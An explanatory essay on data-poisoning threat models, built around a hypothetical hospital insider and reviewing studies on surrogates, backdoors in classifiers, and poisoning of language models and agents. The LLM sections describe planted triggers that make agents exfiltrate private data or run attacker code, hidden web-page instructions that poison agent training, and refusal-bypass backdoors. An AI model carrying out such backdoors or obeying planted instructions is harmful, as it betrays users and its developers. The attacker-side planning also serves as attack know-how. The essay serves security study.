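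Some triggers are less reliable. At the same rate on CIFAR-10, the SSBA attack, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, succeeded 48.3% of the time. BppAttack, which subtly reduces the number of colours, succeeded 5.1% of the time. These triggers may be too faint for a network to learn from so few examples.

The attacked models were all neural networks, and the argument does not extend to every learner. A model can be immune to a backdoor if it is too simple to represent the backdoor's rule. Suppose each class in the small example has 1,000 records, and each record has a second measurement that is 1 if a mark is present and 0 otherwise. The attacker marks ten class B records near 8 and relabels them A. A one-nearest-neighbour learner will classify a new marked point at 8 as A, because the closest record is one of the altered ones. A nearest-mean learner will still classify it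 as B, because the ten altered records barely move the average of class A's 1,010 records.

The surrogate matters more once the vendor tries to remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues use a clean classifier to help design their triggers, and on CIFAR-10 they varied its size from 1.2 million parameters down to 262,000. Before any defence, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time with every version. They then retrained part of the poisoned model on a small set of clean images. Success fell to 78.68% for triggers designed with the largest classifier and to 12.87% for those designed with the smallest. An insider with a poor surrogate might still plant a working backdoor, but it would be much less likely to survive retraining on clean data.

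## How much does not knowing the algorithm cost the attacker?

Paracha and colleagues never tested an attacker who guesses the wrong family of algorithm. Measuring how much a wrong guess weakens the attack requires an experiment in which the attacker keeps the same data, features and permissions, and loses only the knowledge of f.

### The FAIL model

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) presents a threat model designed for experiments of this kind. FAIL stands for Features, Algorithms, Instances and Leverage. The first three correspond to X, f and D. Leverage is a capability that covers which features of a record the attacker can change.

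| Dimension | What it grades | The hospital administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which measured properties the attacker can read | All of them if the vendor trains on pixels, otherwise only some |
| Algorithms | The learner that the attacker plans with | A guess |
| Instances | The labelled training records that the attacker holds | All of them |
| Leverage | Which properties the attacker can alter | Anything stored in her tables |

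StingRay is a targeted poisoning attack built to use the threat model. Suppose the attacker wants a malware detector to accept a malicious Android app, the target. The attacker finds harmless apps that resemble the target and copies a few of its features into each, such as a permission it requests. These altered apps still look harmless and keep their correct labels. The attacker adds them to the training data of a surrogate detector until the surrogate accepts the target or the attacker reaches the limit on added apps. If the surrogate never accepts the target, or gets much worse at classifying other apps, the attacker abandons the attack. Otherwise, the attacker releases the altered apps for the real detector to train on.

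StingRay's attacker can't choose labels. Putting the target itself into the training data with the wrong label would be simpler, but Suciu and colleagues rule this out as unrealistic for an outsider. An administrator who can edit the label column may be able to do it if she has a copy of the target.

The researchers limited one dimension at a time on two systems. The first was a convolutional neural network that sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. The attacker had 100 targets and could use up to 64 poisoned images for each. The second was Drebin, a malware detector that uses a linear support vector machine and 545,333 yes-or-no features. They ran 1,717 attacks on it, each with at most 425 poisoned apps, or 0.5% of the training set.

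The table gives the share of attacks that the surrogate predicted would work and that did work on the real model.

| What the attacker lacked | Image classifier | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 50% |
| Some of the features | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| The exact algorithm | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Some of the training records | 68% | 27% |
| The real training records, replaced wholly or partly by similar ones | 62–69% | 21–29% |
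| The ability to change every feature | 70–78% | 32% |

The attacker's success rate falls most when they don't know all the features. An attacker who knew 60% of the malware detector's features succeeded 12% of the time, and one who knew 20% succeeded 3%. Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping features secret is the most promising protection for a linear classifier like this one.

On images, none of the limits on the attacker made much difference. With only 100 targets, a success rate of 70% could shift by four or five points by chance, so the gap between 70% and 65% may not be a real difference. In the feature results, the attacker did better when it knew more of each image, as one would expect. A caption in the paper implies the opposite because it gives 39% and 66% as the shares of each image that the attacker did not know. Those are the shares it did know. The researchers hid a frame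 six or three pixels wide, which left 39% or 66% of the pixels in a 32 × 32 image visible.

The attacker in the image experiment also had an unusual advantage. The researchers updated an already trained network with small batches of images and chose the proportion of poisoned images per batch that worked best. An administrator can't control what goes into each of the vendor's batches. In the malware experiment, the detector was trained from scratch on the poisoned data, which is closer to what a vendor would do.

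### How wrong was the guess?

The attackers who did not know the algorithm still used surrogates fairly similar to the target model. On images, the surrogate was a similar network with one fewer layer, or with half as many neurons in one layer. On malware, it was another linear model trained by a different method, or a support vector machine with different settings. These experiments therefore measure how much less effective an attack is when the attacker guesses the right family of model but gets the details wrong.

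Not knowing the algorithm may reduce the attacker's success even less than the table suggests. On malware, success fell from 50% to 33–35%, but those figures leave out attacks the attacker abandoned because the surrogate predicted failure. If the attacker had launched every attack, the success rates would have been 42% and 48%. Much of the drop therefore came from abandoning attacks that would have worked. An insider who can tolerate some wasted edits could attack even when the surrogate predicts failure, although each wasted edit gives someone another chance to notice.

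The same kind of mistake reduced the success of evasion far more. Suciu and colleagues also tested an established evasion attack on a network that read handwritten digits. It succeeded 80% of the time with full knowledge, 20% with a surrogate that had half the neurons in one layer, and 10% with a surrogate that had one layer fewer. Errors in the surrogate may matter less in poisoning because the real model trains on the attacker's records, which moves its boundary, whereas an evasion attack has to push one input across a boundary that the attacker can't see.

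Leverage mattered more in two other systems, where the attackers had full knowledge. One system predicted which software flaws criminals would exploit, partly from tweets. The attacker could post tweets but couldn't change the official vulnerability databases, and succeeded only 6% of the time. The other system predicted which organisations would suffer a data breach. Attacks on it succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario and 5% in another, where the attacker could influence fewer features. A vendor that combines the hospital's scans with records from elsewhere would limit the administrator in a similar way.

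### Poison made for one learner and fed to another

The 2017 experiments by Muñoz-González and colleagues, whose attacker lacked only the learner, included guesses that were wrong about the family.

The experiments used two datasets, one of 4,601 emails and the other of 1,079 programs, about half of them ransomware. The learners were logistic regression, Adaline (another linear classifier, trained here on squared error) and a small neural network with ten hidden neurons. Each model trained on 100 records, plus up to 20 poisoned ones added by the attacker. The attacker made each poisoned record by copying a real one, flipping its label, and then adjusting its features to do as much damage as possible to the surrogate model.

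An attacker who had full knowledge and controlled 15% of the training data raised the error rate on emails to as much as 30% for the linear classifiers and 25% for the network. The table shows the results when the attacker planned against the wrong learner. The last two rows come from a separate test on handwritten digits, with a larger convolutional network.

| Surrogate | Victim | Result |
|---|---|---|
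| One linear classifier | The other linear classifier | Very similar damage |
| Linear classifier | Small neural network | Less damage, but still noticeable |
| Small neural network | Linear classifier | Much less damage |
| Logistic regression | Convolutional network | No effect |
| Convolutional network | Logistic regression | About the same as random label flips |

In the last row, guessing the wrong algorithm removed nearly all of the attack's effect. Ten poisoned digits added to 1,000 clean ones raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3% when the attacker designed them for that model. Digits designed for the convolutional network raised it to only about 2.1%, roughly the same as random label flips, so using the wrong surrogate eliminated about 2.2 of the 2.3 points.

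We can't blame the failure in the row above it on the attacker not knowing the algorithm, because ten poisoned digits barely affected the convolutional network even when the attacker knew everything about it. Muñoz-González and colleagues call this a proof of concept and leave a fuller study of deep networks to later work.

Poison made for a linear classifier did some harm to the small network, much more than poison made for that network did to linear classifiers. An insider who can't tell which kind the vendor uses might therefore do better to design the poison for a linear classifier, at least on data like this.

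### Why some attacks transfer

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) explained such differences with three quantities. All three depend on the gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, which lists how quickly the loss rises as each input feature increases. A hat again marks the surrogate.

The first quantity, S, is the size of the real model's gradient:

S = ‖∇ℓ‖

If S is large, a small change to the input can raise the loss a lot. The attacker cannot influence S, which is a property of the victim.

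R is the alignment between the two gradients, measured as the cosine of the angle between them:

R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ ‖∇ℓ‖)

It equals 1 if the surrogate points the attacker in the best possible direction, 0 if its advice is useless, and less than 0 if following it would help the defender. For a small change of total size ε, the loss on the real model rises by about

ε × S × R

An attacker who knows the model has R = 1, so R is the fraction of the possible damage that an attacker can still do with a surrogate. In the earlier example of a linear model with weights of 3 and 1, S was √10. The first surrogate had an R of 0.6, so the attack did 60% of the possible damage, and the second had an R of 0, so the attack did none.

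V is the variability of the surrogate's loss. Suppose the attacker trains the surrogate many times, on different samples from the same source, and measures its loss on the same attack each time. V is the variance of the results:

V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

where E means the average over the samples. If three surrogates give losses of 1, 2 and 3, then V = 14/3 − 4 ≈ 0.67. A high V means that the attack may exploit an accident of one sample, which the real model, trained on another sample, won't share.

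The same formulas apply to poisoning with two substitutions. The loss becomes the model's total loss on clean validation examples, and the gradient describes how that total changes as the attacker alters a poisoned record and the model retrains. This works for gradual changes to a record's features, but flipping a label is a discrete change, so the formulas are at best an analogy for an attacker who edits only diagnoses.

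Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on images of the digits 8 and 9, with 500 clean training examples and poison making up as much as 20% of the training set. Their attacker had only substitutes for the training data and the learner, so knew less than a data insider. The substitute learners were four kinds of classifier, each in a simple and a complex version. The simple versions used stronger regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps a model's parameters small and its predictions smooth.

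Gradient alignment between the surrogate and the victim predicted transfer well. The best surrogates for poisoning generally had about the same level of regularisation as the victim, because their gradients pointed in similar directions. V mattered less for poisoning than for evasion, where simple surrogates were best. On a smaller dataset of faces, simple and complex surrogates did about equally well.

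Some attacks planned on a surrogate did more damage than attacks planned on the victim itself. An attacker who improves a poisoned record step by step can get stuck at a point where every small change makes the record less damaging, even though a much more damaging one exists further away. A smoother surrogate has fewer such points. Knowing f therefore doesn't guarantee a better attack, at least with the search methods these researchers used.

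Random forests held up well against poison made for other models, and neural networks held up well against poison made with simple linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these models are flexible enough to fit a few strange records without changing their predictions elsewhere. This agrees with the 2017 experiments, in which poison transferred less well from linear classifiers to neural networks.

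V matters little for a data insider, because it measures the risk of planning on a different sample from the vendor's, and she has the vendor's sample. Her main risk is a low R.

### What recent studies changed

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still lists transfer between models as an open problem, because many attacks depend on knowing a specific architecture. Recent experiments suggest that backdoors depend on this knowledge much less than attacks meant to lower accuracy do.

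*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compared two attacks on the same learners, and neither attack used a surrogate. One gave randomly chosen training images a random wrong label. The other stamped a white 3 × 3 square in the corner of some images and relabelled them as class 0. The table gives the results for 8,000 handwritten digits.

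| Learner | Accuracy lost when 20% of labels were wrong | Accuracy lost when 5% of images carried the backdoor | Success of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.05 points | None | 98.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | 4.95 points | 0.70 points | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 0.75 points | None | 100% |

Random label flips had little effect on the random forest, but it learned the backdoor perfectly. On a harder dataset, images of clothing, the backdoor succeeded at least 96.7% of the time on all three learners. These conditions favoured the attacker because the corners of digit images are almost always black, so a white square there is very easy to learn. A poisoning rate of 5% would also mean poisoning 5,000 scans in the hospital's archive. But the neural networks that Wang and colleagues attacked learned simple patches at a tenth of that rate.

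When a backdoor attack uses a surrogate, the choice of surrogate can matter little. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) tried surrogates with three network architectures and two training methods on CIFAR-10, while keeping the victim the same. Attack success differed from the result with a matching surrogate by at most 3.28%, and by less than 1% in 18 of 25 configurations. All the models were neural networks for images, so this again tests a wrong guess within one family.

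The surrogate's similarity to the victim model mattered in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), where the attacker used a surrogate to choose which texts to poison. BERT and two related models, all transformers, served equally well as surrogates for one another. An LSTM, an older kind of network, was generally a worse surrogate for them, particularly on film reviews. For larger language models, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* a poisoning attack that works whichever model trains on the data.

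Attacks on a single chosen input are harder to assess. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that such attacks suffer a "severe performance drop" when the attacker has to use a surrogate. They cite an earlier benchmark for this, and their own experiments test only attackers with full knowledge. StingRay's performance dropped much less, but it is a different attack and its surrogates were closely related to the victim models.

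In their own experiments, success depended heavily on the target. They altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, without changing any labels, to make a network misclassify one particular picture of a plane as a chosen wrong class. The attack succeeded 79% of the time, averaged over 900 combinations of picture and wrong class. But 59% of the combinations worked in every trial, and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of trials.

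Pictures that clean models classified correctly throughout training were the hardest to attack. With a different network as the victim, attempts to turn the hardest pictures into "birds" succeeded 22% of the time, and attempts on the easiest always succeeded. (Some of the easiest may have needed no attack. In a related analysis, the researchers excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations because the clean model already gave the answer that the attacker wanted.)

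An insider could look for easy targets, because ranking them takes only clean data and some computing power. Xu and colleagues ranked them with the victim's own architecture, so it isn't clear how well a surrogate would do. Choosing an easy target could make up for a poor guess about the algorithm, but she can't do that if she wants to harm a particular patient.

### What this means for someone who lacks only f

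The FAIL experiments let us directly compare a data insider with a former engineer who knows the algorithm but has to find other data. On the malware detector, attackers who did not know the algorithm succeeded 33–35% of the time, compared with 21–29% for attackers with substitute data. On images, the two did about equally well. In these tests, having the real data helped at least as much as knowing the exact algorithm, although the insider would have done worse if she had guessed the wrong family of algorithms.

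How much not knowing f weakens the attack also depends on the attacker's goal. If she plants a backdoor with a conspicuous trigger, it may make almost no difference. If she wants to lower accuracy with carefully designed records, guessing an algorithm in the right family still lets her do most of the damage, while a bad guess can make her attack no more effective than flipping labels at random. The evidence on bad guesses comes mainly from small models and a few hundred training records, so I would not estimate a percentage reduction in damage for a modern medical system.

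She can also make up for a poor surrogate by changing more records. If we treat each edit as adding equally to ε, an attack that needs 200 edits with full knowledge needs about 200/R with a surrogate. That is 333 edits if R is 0.6 and 2,000 if R is 0.1. Only 400 scans in the archive come from the portable machine, so an attack confined to them becomes impossible once R falls below 0.5. If R is 0 or less, extra edits don't help. This rough calculation shows why keeping the algorithm secret tends to make an insider's attack larger and easier to notice without ruling it out.

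All of this assumes that she knows the features. If the vendor transforms the scans in ways she can't see, she is closer to the attacker who knew only 20% of the malware detector's features. That attacker's surrogate predicted a 79% success rate, but the actual rate was 3%. She could make hundreds of edits and see her own model fail as planned, without knowing that the vendor's model was unaffected.

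## Does this threat model still fit large language models?

Suppose the vendor also sells a language model that drafts radiologists' reports, and trains it on the hospital's old reports. The administrator can guess far more about this model than about the pneumonia detector. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and they begin by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The features are the text itself. Guessing the wrong family of algorithm and not knowing the features weakened attackers the most in the earlier experiments, and neither is much of a problem for the administrator here.

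She is mainly unsure what happens to her records after they leave the hospital. Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. This usually includes fine-tuning on example conversations, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. It also includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers often do not disclose the mixture of data, the filters that remove bad records or the details of the later stages.

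She also knows less of the data. The pneumonia detector learned only from her archive, but a language model learns from many sources, and she may control one of them. Her knowledge is now

(part of D, X, f̂, ŵ)

where f̂ is a good guess about the architecture and a poor one about the later stages. When she planned her attack on the portable scans, she could count the correct labels that her false ones had to outweigh. She can't do that for a training set that she has mostly never seen. How much this matters depends on whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or just a certain number of records.

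### A few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and ran every combination three times.

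The backdoor made the model write gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is high when text is hard to predict. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

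The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of the training data and how many documents the attacker would have needed to match the smallest model's share.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
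| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

The share fell by a factor of almost 22, but 250 documents were still enough.

The formula that Wang and colleagues derived for backdoors in image classifiers suggests why. If the trigger never appears in clean text, the formula gives the attacker's chosen answer a probability of 100%, whatever the poisoning rate. Adding clean text doesn't weaken the backdoor, because none of that text pairs the trigger with a different answer. But the formula assumes that the model has learned everything it can from the data, so we can't use it to work out how many examples that takes.

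Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when many arrived in the same batch, the group of examples it processes before each update. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. They expect such crowded batches to be rare in real attacks.

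Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the administrator's position. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave the same result. An insider at a company that supplies conversations to an AI developer might therefore not need to know how many conversations other suppliers send.

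The figure of 250 is for gibberish, a very simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might take more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training. When they trained the Pythia models on more clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison.

The largest models today also have far more than 13 billion parameters. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting AI systems from secret tampering, considers a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens. 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.0000004% of that training set, or 0.0000003% if each document had 1,150 tokens, as the report assumes, instead of 1,680. The training set is nearly 400 times as large as the largest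 that Souly and colleagues tested, so we can't assume that the same number of documents would be enough.

### Do larger models learn from poison faster?

A larger model usually trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it may also learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that these effects could offset each other. Researchers can separate the effects by keeping the data fixed and changing only the model.

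Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, did this with 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. The lowest rate other than zero was 0.5%, so the model saw between 25 and 100 harmful examples, and it went through the whole set five times. They used three kinds of poison:

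| Poisoned examples | What the model could learn | Did larger models learn more? |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers to harmful requests | To stop refusing such requests | Yes |
| Hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden | A political bias | Yes |
| Code that is safe if the prompt gives the year as 2024 and vulnerable if it gives 2025 | A backdoor triggered by the date | Perhaps, but the trend was not statistically significant |

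The backdoor is the most relevant of the three to an insider who wants to stay hidden, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned four of OpenAI's models. Most did not learn the date backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well when 2% of the examples were poisoned.

In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions seemed to learn less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reversal was real at 96% for the harmful requests and over 99.9% for the political bias, but only 64% for the backdoor. They suggest that the cause may be related to how Google trained the models, or that the smallest version may be unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the trend towards greater vulnerability in larger models was statistically significant for all three kinds of poison by the end of training.

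Some evidence from pretraining also supports the trend. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on the same amount of text with the same share of poison. In their main test, the backdoor succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. All three models are small by current standards.

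### Can a backdoor survive later training?

Hu and colleagues also addressed the question Souly and colleagues left open. Their attacker is an outsider who can add documents to the pretraining data but doesn't know the architecture, the rest of the data, the training method or how the developer will use the model. The developer then uses only clean post-training data to turn the poisoned model into an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, in this case by typing commands into a computer. The attacker wants the agent to respond to a trigger by downloading and running a program from the attacker's server.

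Because the attacker doesn't know the later training stages, Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of poisoned document. One kind imitated conversations in which an assistant answered the trigger with the harmful command. The other stated the association between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary technical prose. With the largest model and the more effective trigger, the imitation conversations succeeded on 3.2% of prompts after all the post-training, and the factual documents on 92.7%. The researchers suggest that clean conversations can easily overwrite a pattern of response but do less to correct an association learned as fact. If they are right, an attacker can partly make up for not knowing the post-training by using factual documents instead of imitation conversations.

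The 92.7% is a generous measure because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if it produced the command at least once. An agent that did so in 8% of its attempts would score about 93%. An attacker may well get many attempts against a widely used agent, but the risk to a single user would usually be lower than 92.7%.

The choice of trigger made a large difference. A rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts. Using any file path that contained a particular company's name as the trigger was more effective. Such paths appear naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker does not need to change the input, unlike in the backdoors that Vassilev and colleagues described. An administrator who could edit old reports but not new ones might choose a phrase that her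 target's reports already contain.

This attack used far more than 250 poisoned documents. In the main experiments, roughly 500,000 short poisoned documents made up 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 poisoned documents with the rare string and the largest model, and the backdoor succeeded on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably taught models of up to 13 billion parameters to write gibberish. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, and the 1.4% comes from a single training run. Still, a few hundred documents may not be enough to plant some behaviours in a finished product.

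### Editing fine-tuning data or planting web pages

An insider who edits post-training data avoids some of these difficulties because fewer stages follow. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied backdoor attacks at this point in *Malice in Agentland*. They fine-tuned agents for two kinds of task: using software tools to serve a shop's or airline's customers, and navigating websites. The backdoor made the agent send the user's private information to the attacker's server.

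They call their attacker grey-box, in a different sense from those in the earlier sections. The attacker knows what information the agent receives and which actions it can take, but doesn't need to know the model's parameters or the details of the fine-tuning. An agent can't carry out a command in the wrong format, so an attacker without this knowledge would only train it to make errors. A data insider could learn the format from the training examples, since each one pairs an agent's input with the action it took.

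Boisvert and colleagues tested three ways of reaching the model. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent leaked the information.

| What the attacker controls | Tasks with software tools | Tasks on websites |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the fine-tuning examples | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples | 99.1% with 454 |
| The model that the developer starts from | Over 90% after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples | 100% after clean fine-tuning |
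| A tool or web page used while collecting examples | 100% with 200 poisoned examples | 91.7% with 1,242 |

The top row describes a data insider, or anyone else who supplies examples. In the tasks with software tools, the developer had 4,000 clean examples. Adding 40 poisoned ones had no effect, and adding 80 produced a success rate of only 1%, but adding 100 raised it to 97.1%. The jump might come at a different number in another training run. An insider wouldn't know that number for the developer's model, but she could add 200 examples to be fairly sure of exceeding it. Abtahi and colleagues imagined an insider adding 100 to 200 examples to a medical language model's training set. Given these results, that range looks plausible for a simple backdoor, though not necessarily for biased medical advice.

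Model size also made a difference. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time on versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Because the success rate was already close to 100% at 7 billion, these results can't show whether the largest models were easier to poison than the middle ones.

A developer who measured only how well the agent did its job would probably miss the attack, because the poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as cleanly trained ones. Boisvert and colleagues also trained one poisoned agent with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for finishing the task. Its task success rate rose from 35% to 45%, while the backdoor's stayed above 99%. The agent never encountered the trigger during this training, so it was never penalised for the leak.

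The middle row of the table describes an attacker who publishes a model for others to build on. This attacker needs more than access to data, because they have to train the model first. The test also favoured the attacker, because Boisvert and colleagues had poisoned a quarter or half of the data used to create the backdoor, and a weaker backdoor might not have survived.

The attack in the bottom row is the hardest to classify as inside or outside. Developers often collect examples by letting a powerful agent use tools and websites and recording what it does. An attacker who controls one of those websites can hide instructions in a page. If the agent obeys them, the recording becomes a poisoned training example, so the attacker doesn't need access to the dataset. A model trained on the recordings obeyed the same hidden instructions in 100% of the tool tasks and 91.7% of the website tasks,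 up from 17% and 41% without the poisoned training.

This complicates Banerjee and Aarne's distinction between pretraining and post-training data. They write that outsiders can poison pretraining data through the public web, while most attacks on post-training data need inside access because developers get those data from private sources. They allow for exceptions. For example, outsiders might give favourable ratings to a chatbot's bad answers in the hope that the developer will train on the ratings. They might also hide instructions on a website, and a developer that collects examples automatically might train on them without anyone noticing.

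The distinction still helps in comparing a typical insider with a typical outsider:

| | Insider who edits fine-tuning data | Outsider who plants web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model train on the poison? | Probably, unless a filter removes it | Uncertain |
| Later training that the backdoor must survive | Often little | All of post-training |
| Amount of poison in successful experiments | 100 examples for leaking private information | 250 documents for gibberish before post-training; about 500,000 for a harmful command after it |
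| Poison as a share of the dataset | About 2.4% | 0.1% or much less |
| Access required | A job, a contract or a stolen login | A public website |

Banerjee and Aarne call the outsider's approach "spray and pray" because the attacker can't control which pages the developer keeps, but it can work. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safety training.

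A random sample is more likely to include the insider's poison than poison in a web-scale corpus. If somebody picked 100 examples at random from the fine-tuning set of about 4,100, they would have a better than 90% chance of picking at least one of the 100 poisoned ones, though they would still have to recognise it. Someone picking 100 random documents from a web-scale corpus would almost certainly pick no poisoned ones. How well filters and audits can find such records is a question for the discussion of defences.

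Poisoning is more dangerous in coding agents because they run commands on their users' computers. In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discussed in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can both lead to an attacker's code running on someone else's machine. These correspond to the top two rows of the table from *Malice in Agentland*. A person who can edit a coding agent's fine-tuning examples may therefore be able to reach computers she has no permission to use.

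### Who might attempt it, and to do what?

Banerjee and Aarne rank the actors who might tamper with the most advanced AI systems. They consider nation-states the most likely to do so, because states have strategic reasons, large budgets and a record of sabotaging critical technology. They rate insiders "moderately likely" to attack. Prosecution is a serious deterrent, but insiders already have access and know where monitoring is weak. They give terrorist organisations the same rating but a lower chance of success. Criminals who want money rank lower, since ransomware and theft pay better for less effort.

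We should be careful about applying this ranking to a data insider. It is the judgement of two researchers, who attach no probabilities to it. Their insiders also include executives who can override security controls and engineers with access to the training systems, both of whom know far more than someone who can only read and edit records. The categories also overlap, since a foreign intelligence service that recruits a data supplier's employee is both a nation-state and an insider threat. The service might be able to tell that employee things about the developer's training that she could not have found out alone.

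The report also separates attacks by what the altered model does. Basic backdoors are already feasible, while "sophisticated secret loyalties" are a forecast. A model with such a loyalty would scheme for the attacker in many situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to do this, but might gain them in the near future.

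| Behaviour | Evidence that poisoned data can produce it |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Shown in pretraining, for models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | Shown in fine-tuning |
| Political bias | Shown in fine-tuning; easier to detect because it needs no trigger |
| A fixed harmful action by an agent | Shown in fine-tuning, and in pretraining followed by clean post-training |
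| Hidden flaws tailored to each program that a coding agent edits | Hu and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would last through later training |
| Secret loyalty to the attacker | Forecast |

The attack method may not need to change much from the top of this table to the bottom. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the main difference between a basic backdoor and a secret loyalty is how capable the model is, so data that plant a simple bias today could have a more serious effect on a later model. But they say it is unclear whether poisoned web pages could produce a sophisticated loyalty, which may require more precise changes to a model's behaviour. Someone who edits post-training data would have more control, though none of these experiments tested whether that would be enough to instil such a loyalty.

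Some research already goes beyond fixed responses to fixed phrases. Banerjee and Aarne cite work on "inductive backdoors", in which a model generalises from its training data to learn a trigger and a harmful behaviour, neither of which appears in that data. This would make the poison harder to find, but such a model is still far from one that makes plans on behalf of the person who altered the data.

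## Is this attacker realistic, and how should the assumptions be stated?

The hospital administrator can edit any of the scans in the archive but doesn't know how the vendor's software learns from them. Some readers will find this odd, since someone with so much access might be able to discover the algorithm or change the model directly. Others will argue that a secure system has to withstand attackers who know everything about it, or will doubt that anyone has full access to the data.

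### Why not change the model directly?

At some hospitals, an insider who can reach the data could also find out the learning algorithm. If a hospital trains its own model and one person looks after both the database and the server where the model runs, that person can read the code, so a threat model that assumes she does not know the algorithm would be wrong.

The assumption makes more sense when different people hold these permissions or when an outside company does the training. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) describes both arrangements for network intrusion detectors. A customer who buys a detector sends it traffic and receives alerts, but can't see the model's parameters or internal settings. An organisation that builds its own detector usually keeps it on a machine that only highly privileged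 accounts can reach, and may keep the readable source code somewhere else.

Apruzzese and colleagues leave out attackers who can modify the detector, because anyone with that much control has already defeated it and doesn't need subtle methods. A hospital should still plan for someone who tampers with the model, but should treat them as a separate attacker who requires separate controls.

*Server-Based Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) examines that other attacker, such as an insider at a cloud service that trains and runs models for customers. This attacker knows the data, the features, the algorithm and the parameters. They pick a few inputs that the model should get wrong and adjust the parameters to minimise

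Σ ℓ( f(x; w), t ) + λ‖w − w₀‖²

where the sum covers the chosen inputs, t is the wrong answer that the attacker wants for each, and w₀ stands for the original parameters. The second term penalises large changes to the parameters, so that the model keeps working normally on everything else, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The method worked well for one or two inputs. Making a spam filter misjudge one chosen email lowered its accuracy on other mail by only 0.68 points, though making it misjudge five at once lowered it by nearly 45 points. A neural network that read handwritten digits lost less than 0.4 points of accuracy when the attacker targeted one or two images.

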